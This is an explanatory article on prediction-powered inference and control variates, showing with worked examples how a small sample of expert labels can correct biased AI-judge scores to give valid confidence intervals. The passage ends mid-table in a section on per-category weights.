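# Statistically valid estimates from a few expert labels and many model judgments

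## Why are neither judge scores nor a few expert labels enough on their own?

An AI judge is a language model that grades another AI model's outputs, such as answers, summaries or code, by giving a verdict ("right" or "wrong") or a score, say from 1 to 5. Developers and researchers rely on judges because qualified people are slow and expensive, while a judge can grade thousands of outputs in an hour. But judges make mistakes, and their mistakes tend to be in the same direction. A family of statistical methods, some of them decades older than language models, deals with this by combining expert and judge grades. Experts grade a small random sample, which shows how far off the judge is, and the judge grades a much larger set, which adds precision. Prediction-powered inference is the best known of the recent methods.

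### Two estimates of one error rate

Take a developer who wants to know what share of a model's outputs experts would call wrong. That share, over all the outputs the model produces, is the target. (Experts err too, but these methods treat their labels as correct.) The developer picks 200 outputs at random, and both the experts and a judge grade every one of them:

| | Judge: wrong | Judge: acceptable | Total |
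|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Expert: acceptable | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

These n = 200 outputs are the expert sample. The judge alone then grades another N = 10,000 random outputs from the same source, the judged pool, and marks 26% of them as wrong.

The experts called 40 of 200 outputs wrong, or 20%. A different random 200 might have given 18% or 23%. The variance of the estimate measures this scatter from sample to sample, and its square root is the standard error. For a share p in a random sample of n, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which comes to 2.8 percentage points here. Going 1.96 standard errors (5.5 points) to either side of 20% gives a 95% confidence interval of 14.5% to 25.5%. The 95% means that if the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the target. The share that actually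 contain it is the interval's coverage.

An interval that wide is of little use, because the true error rate could be one in seven or one in four. Narrowing it takes many more expert labels, since the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. Halving the margin takes 800 labels, and a margin of one point takes about 6,150.

The same formula gives the judge's 10,000 grades a margin of 0.9 points. The naive estimate of the model's error rate is then 26.0% plus or minus 0.9, which looks six times as precise as the experts' figure. But the margin measures only how much the judge's average would change if the judge graded a different 10,000 outputs, not how far that average is from the model's true error rate.

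### Why more judge scores do not help

The distance between the naive estimate and the target splits into two parts:

naive estimate − target = (judge's average in the pool − judge's long-run average) + (judge's long-run average − target)

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. The second is bias, the error that would remain even if the judge graded every output, so it doesn't depend on N. With a million judge grades, the margin of error would fall below 0.1 percentage points, but the interval would still be centered around 26%.

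So the extra data can do harm. In the expert sample, the judge called 23% of outputs wrong and the experts 20%, which suggests a bias of about 3 points, though 200 outputs are too few to estimate it precisely. Suppose the bias is exactly 3 points, so that the target is 23%. An interval from 200 judge grades then contains the target 84% of the time. At 1,000 grades coverage drops to 42%, and at 10,000 the interval almost never contains the target. The 10,000 grades are also no more accurate than the experts' 200 labels, since a typical sample of 200 expert labels would also miss by about 3 points, but the experts' interval is wide enough to account for that error.

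Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a milder version of this decline in real judge scores. He used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. His target was the average verdict of three judges under five wordings of the prompt. Intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but coverage fell to 78% by 2,000 matches. Because the target is an average of judges, the 78% doesn't reflect any error that all the judges share, and coverage of the experts' verdict could well be worse.

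Survey researchers call this pattern the big data paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey, with a median sample of about 25,000, was off by 37% on average, while the smaller one, with about 2,700 respondents, was off by 14%.

Asking the judge again does not remove bias either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes random instability, where the same judge changes its verdict between trials, from systematic bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Averaging over repeated trials reduces the instability but not the bias. Even a very stable judge can be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models released between 2024 and March 2026 and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash,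 that scored above 0.95 for self-agreement while favoring one position by more than ten percentage points.

Present evidence suggests that better judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the weakest of eight judges changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and one of the strongest still changed 14.7%. The direction of the bias also varies. The judge in the running example is too strict, but AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that were far too lenient when grading feedback on students' Python programs. They accepted over 96% of the correct outputs and caught fewer than 25% of the wrong ones. If a fifth of outputs were wrong, a judge like that would report an error rate of about 8% at most.

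Raw judge labels give valid intervals in one case, when the judge's errors are random and average to zero within every group under study. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) adds that this is "rarely the case in practice".

### Agreement with experts as a safeguard

Many researchers check a model judge against a small set of human grades before trusting its other scores. If agreement is high, they analyze the judge's scores as though people had given them. The running example shows what this check can miss.

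Judge and experts agree on 174 of the 200 outputs, or 87%. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. The experts call 20% of outputs wrong and the judge 23%, so two unrelated graders with those habits would both say "wrong" on 4.6% of outputs and both say "acceptable" on 61.6%, which makes 66.2% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the graders fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.870 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662) = 0.62

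A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.62 is "substantial" on the widely used Landis and Koch scale. Kappa is a stricter measure than raw agreement. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48 on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences.

Kappa hardly depends on the direction of the disagreements. The judge and the experts both call 30 of the 200 outputs wrong and both accept 144, which leaves 26 disagreements. If these split evenly, 13 each way, the judge's overall error rate matches the experts' and kappa is 0.61. If only the judge says "wrong" in all 26 cases, the judge overstates the error rate by 13 percentage points, and kappa is 0.62.

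Correlation, the usual measure for numeric scores, reveals even less about whether a judge's scores are too high or too low on average. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of grades rise and fall together over individual outputs; for the 200 outputs in the example, it is 0.62. A judge that gave every essay exactly half a point more than the experts did would have a correlation of 1, but all its averages would be half a point too high.

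### False findings on raw judge scores

Arawjo (2026) used simulations to study how much this matters for research in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, published in September 2026 together with a software package called evalstats. He generated two or more groups of outputs with the same true quality, gave them judge scores with known faults, and ran ordinary significance tests on those scores. Since no real difference existed, a test at the usual 5% level should report a difference in 5% of runs. Any rate above that is an excess of false positives.

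The simulated judges varied in two main respects. Their noise ran from almost none to so much that the judge was barely better than chance. Their bias ran up to 0.30 standard deviations of the true scores, and in the cases that matter most it favored one group over another, as happens when a judge likes long answers and one system writes longer ones. (A shift that is the same for every group cancels when one subtracts one group's average from another's, though it would still spoil a single error rate like the one in the example.) Averaged over some 2,000 scenarios per test, many of them with no bias at all, tests on the raw scores gave false positives in 15% to 17% of runs. Sorting the runs by how well judge and humans agreed gave a less expected result:

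| Scores | Agreement measure | False positives on raw judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Quadratic-weighted kappa, intraclass correlation | Worst at 0.80–0.90; back to 5% only above 0.99 |
| 1 to 7 | Same measures | Worst at 0.92–0.95 |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Pearson correlation | Rise steadily with agreement |
| Right or wrong | Cohen's kappa | Fall with agreement, but still about 37% at 0.81 |

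Quadratic-weighted kappa is a version of kappa for ordered scales that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Intraclass correlation, in the form used here, also counts constant differences between graders as disagreement. Neither measure protected against error, and plain percent agreement was no safer on numeric scores, because the same percentage could occur with little risk of error or with near-certain error.

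A judge that agrees more closely with the experts can produce more false findings, because noise hides bias. For example, a judge might favor one of two groups of 100 essays by 0.3 standard deviations, even though the groups are equal in quality. If the judge is also very noisy, with a correlation of about 0.45 with the experts, its scores scatter so widely that a t-test, the standard comparison of two averages, reports a difference only about 16% of the time. Without the noise, the correlation rises to 0.99 and the test reports a difference 56% of the time, although the bias is the same size. In Arawjo's control runs, where judges had noise but no bias, the false-positive rate stayed at 5% throughout.

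On a 1-to-5 scale, the risk drops at the highest levels of agreement because of rounding. When almost no noise is left, a bias of less than half a point disappears when the score is rounded back to the expert's grade. A 7-point scale has finer steps relative to its spread, so the risk peaks at a higher level of agreement, and a continuous scale has no rounding to remove the bias. With right-or-wrong grades, the bias can't exceed the share of outputs on which judge and expert disagree, so higher agreement does limit it. The limit is loose, though. At a kappa of 0.81, which Landis and Koch would call "almost perfect", the false-positive rate was still more than seven times the nominal rate.

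These percentages depend on the biases written into the simulated judges, and they are not an estimate of how many published findings are false. Arawjo also tried real judges on real items and got far higher rates, from 57% to 97% depending on the test, but made that set-up deliberately harsh by having a different judge model score each group.

His demonstration on student essays is closer to ordinary practice. It uses 860 essays by US students learning English, on four topics whose average grades from trained raters were nearly the same (3.06 to 3.15 on a 5-point scale, p = 0.47 for any difference). Six models from six providers graded the essays, and he averaged their scores. He then checked the panel, as a careful researcher would, against 30 random essays per topic with two human ratings each, and found a reassuring quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.66. Yet the topics differed significantly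 in a standard test on the raw judge scores (p = 0.00019), as did three of the six pairs of topics. The panel had overrated essays on "being busy" by 0.15 points and underrated those on "distance learning" by 0.06. He repeated the human check 300 times with a fresh set of essays each time, and the median kappa was 0.63. The false finding remained every time because the judge scores did not depend on which essays were checked. After a correction based on the human grades, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

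Arawjo picked the four topics because the human grades barely differed, so the case shows that a well-checked panel can mislead, but not how often that happens. Bias can also hide a real effect. In a companion example with made-up data, a judge that rewarded length scored a plainer writing style 0.08 points lower than the old one, although the plainer style was actually 1.5 points better on a 25-point rubric.

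In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. About 31% of the conclusions from the best models then available differed from those that human labels supported, and half did with small models. Most of the errors were missed effects. Current models are much more capable, so 31% is probably too high for them, but a model's accuracy on the task accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that the analysis could explain.

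In the same study, 100 human labels alone guarded against false positives better than 100,000 model labels did, but overall error was still about 20% with 1,000 human labels. Small samples can give accurate estimates of uncertainty, but they often miss real differences. In Arawjo's simulations, a t-test restricted to the human-labeled items detected a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations in about one run in six.

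## How does a small expert sample correct a large set of judge scores?

The 200 outputs that both the experts and the judge graded show roughly how much the judge's average differs from the experts'. Subtracting that difference from the judge's average over the pool removes the bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this subtraction into a general method with a valid confidence interval. The method, called PPI, works with any machine-learning predictions, such as protein structures or forest cover estimated from satellite images. In the evaluation of AI models, the judge's grade is a prediction of the grade an expert would give.

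### The estimate and its interval

In the running example, the judge called 26% of the pool wrong. In the expert sample it called 23% wrong and the experts 20%. The gap of 3 points is the correction term (the paper's word is "rectifier"), and PPI subtracts it:

estimate = judge's average in the pool − (judge's average in the expert sample − experts' average in the expert sample)

= 26% − (23% − 20%) = 23.0%

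Reordering the sum as 20% + (26% − 23%) shows why the answer is higher than the experts' own 20%. The judge found a lower fault rate in the expert sample (23%) than in the pool (26%), which suggests that the 200 outputs happened to be slightly better than usual.

The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes two lines. Let J be the judge's grade of a random output and Y the expert's, each 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable", and let E[ ] stand for the long-run average:

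E[estimate] = E[J] − (E[J] − E[Y])

= E[Y], which is the target.

The judge's long-run average cancels out of the estimate, whatever it is. A bad judge therefore makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average, even if the judge grades by coin flip or mixes up "right" and "wrong".

The pool and the expert sample are separate random draws, so their variances add up:

variance = Var(J) / N + Var(J − Y) / n

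The pool contributes 0.26 × 0.74 / 10,000, or 0.000019, to the variance of the estimate. In the expert sample, J − Y is +1 for the 16 outputs that only the judge called wrong, −1 for the 10 that only the experts called wrong, and 0 for the other 174. The variance of J − Y is the share of disagreements minus the square of the correction term, 0.13 − 0.03² = 0.1291, and dividing by 200 gives the sample's contribution, 0.000646. The two contributions add up to 0.000665, so the standard error is 2.6 points and the 95% interval is 23.0% ± 5.1 points, or 17.9% to 28.1%.

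The experts' labels alone gave a margin of 5.5 points, so the 10,000 judge grades improved precision about as much as 40 more expert labels would have. The gain is small because 97% of the variance comes from the expert sample. A pool of a million outputs would reduce the margin only to 5.0 points, because the size of the judge's bias would be as uncertain as before. Adding 200 expert labels instead would reduce it to about 3.6. With a pool of only 1,000 outputs, the margin would be 5.7 points, slightly worse than without the judge.

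The interval still includes the naive estimate of 26%. The correction term is estimated at 3 points, plus or minus 5, so 200 labels aren't enough to establish that this judge is too strict. PPI includes that uncertainty in its margin of error.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on fully labeled datasets, including galaxy images and data on deforestation in the Amazon. They hid most of the labels and repeated each analysis on 100 random splits. In every application, the interval computed by treating predictions as true labels missed the true value. The PPI intervals remained valid and were narrower than those computed from the labels alone.

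### What the proof requires

The judge's average score cancels out only if it has the same expected value in the pool and the expert sample. That holds when the developer draws both at random from the same population of outputs. If the experts instead grade the outputs that users complained about, the judge's error on those may be quite different from its error on the rest.

The judge's model, prompt, grading instructions and anything else that affects its grades must also be fixed independently of the expert labels. If a developer rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the 200 expert labels, the correction term will look too small and the interval will be too narrow. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this "double-dipping". They add the practical condition that the prediction model has the inputs it needs for every case, which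 means that a judge must be able to grade every output in both sets.

The proof does not assume that the judge is accurate, but the interval needs enough expert labels for the normal approximation to hold. Arawjo's published software, for example, reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

### How a poor judge makes the estimate worse

Unbiasedness is compatible with a very wide interval. Suppose a different judge grades the same outputs and calls just as many wrong, 46 of the 200 and 26% of the pool, but often picks the wrong ones:

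| | Poor judge: wrong | Poor judge: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Expert: acceptable | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The correction term is again 3 points and the estimate is again 23.0%. But the judge and the experts now disagree on 54 outputs instead of 26. This raises the variance of J − Y from 0.129 to 0.269 and the margin from 5.1 points to 7.2. About 117 expert labels would give the same margin without any judge, so using this judge is in effect discarding 83 of the 200 labels.

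The poor judge's grades carry some information, since it flags 40% of the outputs that experts call wrong and 19% of those they accept. But PPI in this form gives the judge's grades full weight, and noise in them adds to the variance of the correction term. A judge that called everything acceptable would give a narrower margin. Its average would be zero in both sets, so the formula would return the experts-only estimate of 20%, with its margin of 5.5 points. That judge would also agree with the experts on 80% of outputs, compared with 73% for the poor judge.

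Song and colleagues give a formula for the difference in variance between PPI and the labels alone. When the pool is much larger than the expert sample, PPI has lower variance only if the covariance of the two sets of grades is more than half the variance of the judge's grades. For right-or-wrong grades, this means that the share of outputs the experts mark wrong must be more than 50 percentage points higher among outputs the judge marks wrong than among those it accepts. For the original judge, the two shares are 65% (30 of 46) and 6% (10 of 154), a difference of about 59 points. For the poor judge, they are 35% and 16%.

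*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical example of this problem. It ranked seven protein language models by how well their scores correlated with laboratory measurements, using another model's predictions to supplement a small number of those measurements. Plain PPI did worse than using the small set of measurements alone. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's grades by a weight that shrinks toward zero when the grades carry little information.

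### Medians and other targets

An average is one of many quantities that can be defined as the value that makes some loss as small as possible. The average minimizes the mean squared distance to the grades, the median minimizes the mean absolute distance, and the coefficients of a regression minimize its prediction error. PPI extends to all of these by correcting the loss instead of the final number. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) writes the recipe for an AI judge. For any candidate value θ:

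corrected loss(θ) = average loss of the judge's grades in the pool + (average loss of the experts' grades − average loss of the judge's grades, both in the expert sample)

The proof is the same as before. At every θ, the judge's long-run loss cancels and the experts' loss remains, so the value that minimizes the corrected loss estimates the target. With squared distance, this estimate is exactly 26% − (23% − 20%), as in the running example.

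The median, for example, is the value with the smallest total distance to all the scores. Raising a candidate value θ slightly moves it away from the scores below it and closer to those above, so the total is smallest when half the scores lie on each side. An interval for the median therefore includes the values of θ for which the corrected share of scores at or below θ is close to 50%. That share is an average of yes-or-no answers ("is this score at or below θ?"), so the developer can apply ordinary PPI to it.

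Suppose experts and judge score essays from 0 to 100, again with 200 essays in the expert sample and 10,000 in the pool, and the judge is somewhat generous:

| Candidate median | Judge at or below, pool | Judge at or below, expert sample | Experts at or below | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 33% | 35% | 43% | 41% |
| 68 | 38% | 40% | 48% | 46% |
| 70 | 42% | 44% | 52% | 50% |
| 72 | 46% | 48% | 55.5% | 53.5% |
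| 74 | 51% | 52.5% | 60% | 58.5% |

The estimated median is 70, whereas the judge's median is almost 74. If the judge and the experts put 32 of the 200 essays on opposite sides of 70, the corrected share at 70 has a margin of 5.5 percentage points, and the margin should be about the same at neighboring candidates. The interval includes every candidate whose corrected share is between 44.5% and 55.5%. Those candidates include 68, 70 and 72, and a finer grid of candidates would put the ends of the interval near 67 and 73. The standard method assumes that ties are rare, so ratings from 1 to 5 need a modified version.

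Angelopoulos and colleagues used this procedure to study how yeast DNA sequences affect gene expression. To show that the median expression level was above five, they needed 764 laboratory measurements when they also used predictions, compared with 900 when they used measurements alone.

Testing one candidate at a time works for a single number but soon becomes impossible for targets with several parts, such as regression coefficients. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (*PPI++*, 2023) solved this by minimizing the corrected loss directly and computing error bars for the result.

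### Two models on the same prompts

Evaluators often care more about which of two models is better than about one model's error rate. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) treat the difference between two models' scores on the same input as a single grade. The estimate is the average judge difference in the pool, minus the average amount by which judge differences exceed expert differences in the expert sample. The variance formula is also the same, with differences in place of grades.

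Grading both models on the same prompts reduces the margin of error in comparing them, because some prompts are hard for every model. Suppose experts grade models A and B on the same 200 prompts and find that only A is wrong on 19 and only B is wrong on 11. A's error rate is then 4 points higher, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. If the experts graded each model on its own 200 prompts and found error rates of 20% and 16%, the difference would also be 4 points, but the margin of error would be 7.5 points.

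Gao and colleagues checked six machine translation datasets and found that separate inputs were almost never more efficient, although in theory they could be for some data. With PPI, separate inputs raised the variance by an average of 11% in the most favorable dataset and 167% in the least favorable. With human scores alone, the average increase ranged from 16% to 181%.

In a paired comparison, the judge's score differences between the two models have to track the experts' differences, which is harder than tracking the experts' scores. A judge may correlate well with experts over individual outputs mainly because both give low scores on hard prompts, and subtracting one model's score from the other's removes much of that shared pattern.

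For the translation data, Gao and colleagues used GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, as one of their judges. Its scores alone gave very narrow 95% intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals corrected using a tuned weight contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. In simulations with few labels and occasional extreme scores, however, the standard corrected test gave false positives too often. A permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences that arise when the signs are flipped at random, was more reliable. However, it detects fewer real differences and assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

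Researchers often prefer rank-based tests for ratings, because ratings rarely follow a bell curve. Arawjo implemented PPI versions of nine common tests, including the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired scores and the Mann-Whitney test for separate groups.

### Ratings, win rates and leaderboards

The same method works for a mean rating, which is also an average. The proof holds even if the experts rate from 1 to 5 and the judge from 0 to 100, but the judge's larger numbers would make the margin of error very wide unless they were rescaled.

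A win rate is also an average. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) defines it as the average human preference for one model's answer over another's across a set of prompts. The judge predicts which answer a person would choose, and PPI corrects the average of these predictions with a sample of human choices. If the two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally in both directions, the 50-point condition means that the judge must agree with people on more than three quarters of the comparisons. Otherwise, the untuned estimate will be worse than one based on the human votes alone.

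Leaderboards compare many models at once, and 20 models already make 190 pairs. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, also used in chess, which gives each model a single score. The probability that model A beats model B then depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Fitting the scores is a form of logistic regression, which minimizes a loss, so the recipe for corrected losses applies. Boyeau and colleagues tried it on 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 language models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They kept only a few of the human votes and added the judge's choices with a tuned weight. The resulting scores were more accurate than those from the same human votes alone, and the confidence intervals were narrower but still had the right coverage.

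Bradley-Terry scores imply that if model A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should tend to beat C. Real preferences often break this rule. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) avoids the assumption by using win rates, and applies PPI to give each model a set of possible ranks instead of a single rank. Such sets can be very wide when human votes are scarce. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a math leaderboard from October 2026 on which the top model could have had any rank from 1 to 29.

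Sargent and colleagues treat win rates, Bradley-Terry scores and mean ratings as cases of one problem, because each is the value at which some average equals zero. PPI corrects that average. They also don't assume that human votes are a simple random sample. Ranking sites often choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes, for instance to separate two models with similar scores. The method therefore weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would pick that pair. If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the target is the set of scores that fits them best when every pair counts equally, so the site's choice of pairs doesn't change the target.

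### True positive rates and other classifier measures

Some targets are neither simple averages nor natural minimizers of a loss. For a filter meant to catch harmful outputs, the true positive rate is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags. If the filter gives a score, the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one. Estimating these targets takes many expert labels. If experts find 40 harmful outputs among 200 and the filter flags 30 of them, the estimated true positive rate is 75%. Its margin of error is 13 points because only the labels on the 40 harmful outputs count toward the estimate.

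Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend PPI to such measures by correcting the finished estimate. The evaluator calculates the measure from the experts' labels, then twice more with the judge's labels as the truth, once in the expert sample and once in all the data:

estimate = measure from expert labels + weight × (measure from judge labels, all data − measure from judge labels, expert sample)

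Suppose the judge's labels show the filter catching 70% of harmful outputs in the expert sample and 66% in all the data. With a weight of 1, the expert-label estimate of 75% is corrected to 75% + (66% − 70%) = 71%. The method works for any estimate that behaves, in large samples, like an average of separate contributions from each output, as most common statistics do.

In simulations with 1,000 labeled cases and 2,500 repetitions, Zou and colleagues found coverage close to the intended level for all three measures. Better predictions gave larger gains. Replacing the predictions with random numbers still reduced the variance for true and false positive rates, though not for the AUC or a plain average. This happens because a labeled sample with unusually many flagged outputs tends to overstate both rates, and the larger dataset shows how often the filter flags outputs overall.

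The classifier under test can also be the judge, as when a developer wants to know what share of wrong answers the judge catches. Zou and colleagues show that the judge's own predictions on the pool can still make the estimates of its true positive rate, false positive rate and AUC more precise, without a second judge. This requires a judge that gives probabilities, because if it gives only verdicts and those serve as the truth, its true positive rate is 100% in both sets of data and the correction is always zero. Even probabilities don't help with the judge's mean squared error, because its predictions have zero error when measured against themselves. A more precise estimate of that error requires more expert labels or predictions from a separate model.

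## How much weight should the judge's scores get?

In the running example, the judge marked 26% of the pool wrong but only 23% of the expert sample, so PPI raised the experts' 20% by the full 3 points. That is probably too much, because this judge makes many mistakes and a 3-point rise in its "wrong" verdicts likely reflects a smaller rise in real errors. Multiplying the judge's grades by a weight below 1 makes the adjustment smaller, and a formula much older than PPI gives the weight that minimizes the margin of error.

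### Control variates

The formula comes from a technique called control variates. Suppose a doctor wants to know the average weight of a town's adults and weighs 200 of them, picked at random. The doctor also knows the average height of all the adults in the town. If the 200 are on average 2 cm taller than the town's adults, they are probably heavier too, so the doctor should lower the estimate a little. Some samples are too tall and others too short, so over many samples the adjustments average out to zero and add no bias. They lower the variance because they cancel part of the random error from who was picked.

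In AI evaluation, the experts' grades correspond to weight and the judge's grades to height, and the pool gives the judge's average over a very large number of outputs. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang used control variates this way in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), five years before PPI. Their "judges" were automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference text. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes PPI's variance reduction as a direct instance of the control variate principle.

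### The best weight

Let λ (lambda) be the weight on the judge's grades:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average in the pool − judge's average in the expert sample)

Setting λ = 0 gives the experts' average alone, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. The two judge averages have the same expected value, so the bracketed difference is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

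The variance does depend on λ. As before, Y is the expert's grade and J the judge's. The expert sample contributes Var(Y − λJ)/n and the pool contributes λ²Var(J)/N. Written out, the sum is

variance = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, J) + λ²(1 + n/N) Var(J)] / n

Cov(Y, J) is the covariance, which is positive when the two grades tend to rise and fall together. The middle term is the benefit of the judge, and it grows in proportion to λ. The last term is the noise that the judge's grades bring in, and it grows with the square of λ. A small weight therefore helps whenever the covariance is positive, and a large enough weight always hurts. The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to λ is zero:

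λ = Cov(Y, J) / [(1 + n/N) Var(J)]

Putting this weight back into the formula gives

variance = Var(Y)/n × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between judge and expert grades over individual outputs. The experts' labels alone have a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the square bracket is the share of that variance that remains. It can't exceed 1, because ρ² can't be negative. With the ideal weight, then, even a useless judge does no harm.

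If the pool is much larger than the expert sample, n/N is close to zero and using the judge's scores removes a share ρ² of the variance. Because the correlation is squared, it must be at least 0.71 to halve the number of expert labels needed, as Chaganty and colleagues point out. The pool also has to be large, because the share removed is only ρ²/2 when the pool is the same size as the expert sample. If the judge's correlation is perfect, the estimate is as precise as if the experts had graded all n + N outputs.

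### The weight in the running example

The judge and the experts both said "wrong" on 15% of the 200 outputs, so the covariance is 0.15 − 0.23 × 0.20 = 0.104. The judge's variance in the sample is 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177 and the experts' is 0.16. This gives

λ = 0.104 / (1.02 × 0.177) = 0.58

ρ² = 0.104² / (0.177 × 0.16) = 0.38

estimate = 20% + 0.58 × (26% − 23%) = 21.7%

Experts rejected 65% of the outputs that the judge marked wrong and 6% of those it accepted, a difference of 59 points. Each additional "wrong" verdict in the pool therefore corresponds to about 0.59 additional errors, which is roughly the weight the verdict gets. The factor of 1.02 lowers the weight slightly because the pool is finite.

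The remaining share of the variance is 1 − 0.38/1.02, or 63%, and the margin of error falls from 5.5 points to 4.4. The 200 expert labels now have an effective sample size of 200/0.63, or about 320, which is the number of labels that would give the same precision without a judge. The table also includes the poor judge from the previous section, which flagged just as many outputs but often the wrong ones.

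| Method | Weight | Estimate | Margin (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0 | 20.0% | 5.5 | 200 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 23.0% | 5.1 | 241 |
| Best weight | 0.58 | 21.7% | 4.4 | 320 |
| Plain PPI, poor judge | 1 | 23.0% | 7.2 | 117 |
| Best weight, poor judge | 0.19 | 20.6% | 5.4 | 208 |

The variance is a parabola in λ, so any weight between zero and twice the best one gives a lower variance than the expert labels alone. For the original judge, twice the best weight is 1.15, so plain PPI, which uses a weight of 1, is just within the range. For the poor judge it is 0.38, which is why plain PPI wasted so many labels.

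PPI++ is this estimator, extended to other targets that minimize a loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of λ "power tuning". Their software estimates the judge's variance from the pool and the expert sample together, which in the example would give a weight of 0.53 and an estimate of 21.6%. They tested the method on simulated grades with a standard deviation of 1 and created the predictions by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. Tuning gave about the same intervals as plain PPI at the lowest noise level and about the same as the labels alone at the highest. It helped most at the middle level, where the noise is as large as the spread of the grades. Plain PPI then gains nothing over the labels alone, but a weight of about one half cuts the variance nearly in half.

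In practice, the developer has to estimate λ from the same expert labels, so the guarantee that using the judge's scores won't make the estimate worse holds only in large samples. With few labels, the weight can be unstable. Chaganty and colleagues show that estimating λ also introduces a small bias, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes negligible.

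### Why a very biased judge can still help

The judge's bias doesn't affect the variance, because the formula depends on the judge only through its correlation with the expert labels. That correlation stays the same if the judge takes a point off every grade.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) gives an example using R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, 52.5% of which experts had marked as unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, marked about 65.5% as unsafe, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers kept 100 random expert labels and hid the rest. Combining those labels with the judge's verdicts gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels alone would give, depending on how the researchers chose which conversations to label. The formula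 predicts about 140 for a simple random sample. The pool of 468 unlabeled conversations was less than five times the size of the labeled sample, and a much larger pool would raise the prediction to about 153.

A more capable judge isn't necessarily less biased. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check mathematical proofs and recorded its verdict after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning brought its verdicts closer to the true labels on individual proofs but did not generally reduce its bias. The longer reasoning was still useful because the expert labels remove the bias.

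Even a judge that tends to contradict the experts can help. Suppose a coding error swaps "wrong" and "acceptable" in all the judge's grades. The correlation becomes −0.62 and the best weight −0.58. The judge's averages become 74% in the pool and 77% in the expert sample, so the estimate is 20% − 0.58 × (74% − 77%), again 21.7%, with the same margin. With plain PPI, the estimate from the 200 labels would be only as precise as one from 58 expert labels alone. For some targets, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, software may restrict the weight λ to between 0 and 1 to keep the computation well behaved, and a reversed judge then doesn't improve the estimate. Averages don't need this restriction.

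### Separate weights for different kinds of output

A judge may be reliable on factual questions, where it can look for a definite answer, and unreliable on open-ended ones. A single weight is then too low for the first kind and too high for the second. Suppose that half of all outputs are of each kind and that the 200 in the expert sample divide as follows:

| Kind of output | Both say wrong | Only experts | Only judge | Both accept | Squared correlation | Best weight |
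|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 22 | 2 | 2 | 74 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Open-ended | 8 | 8 | 14 | 70 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

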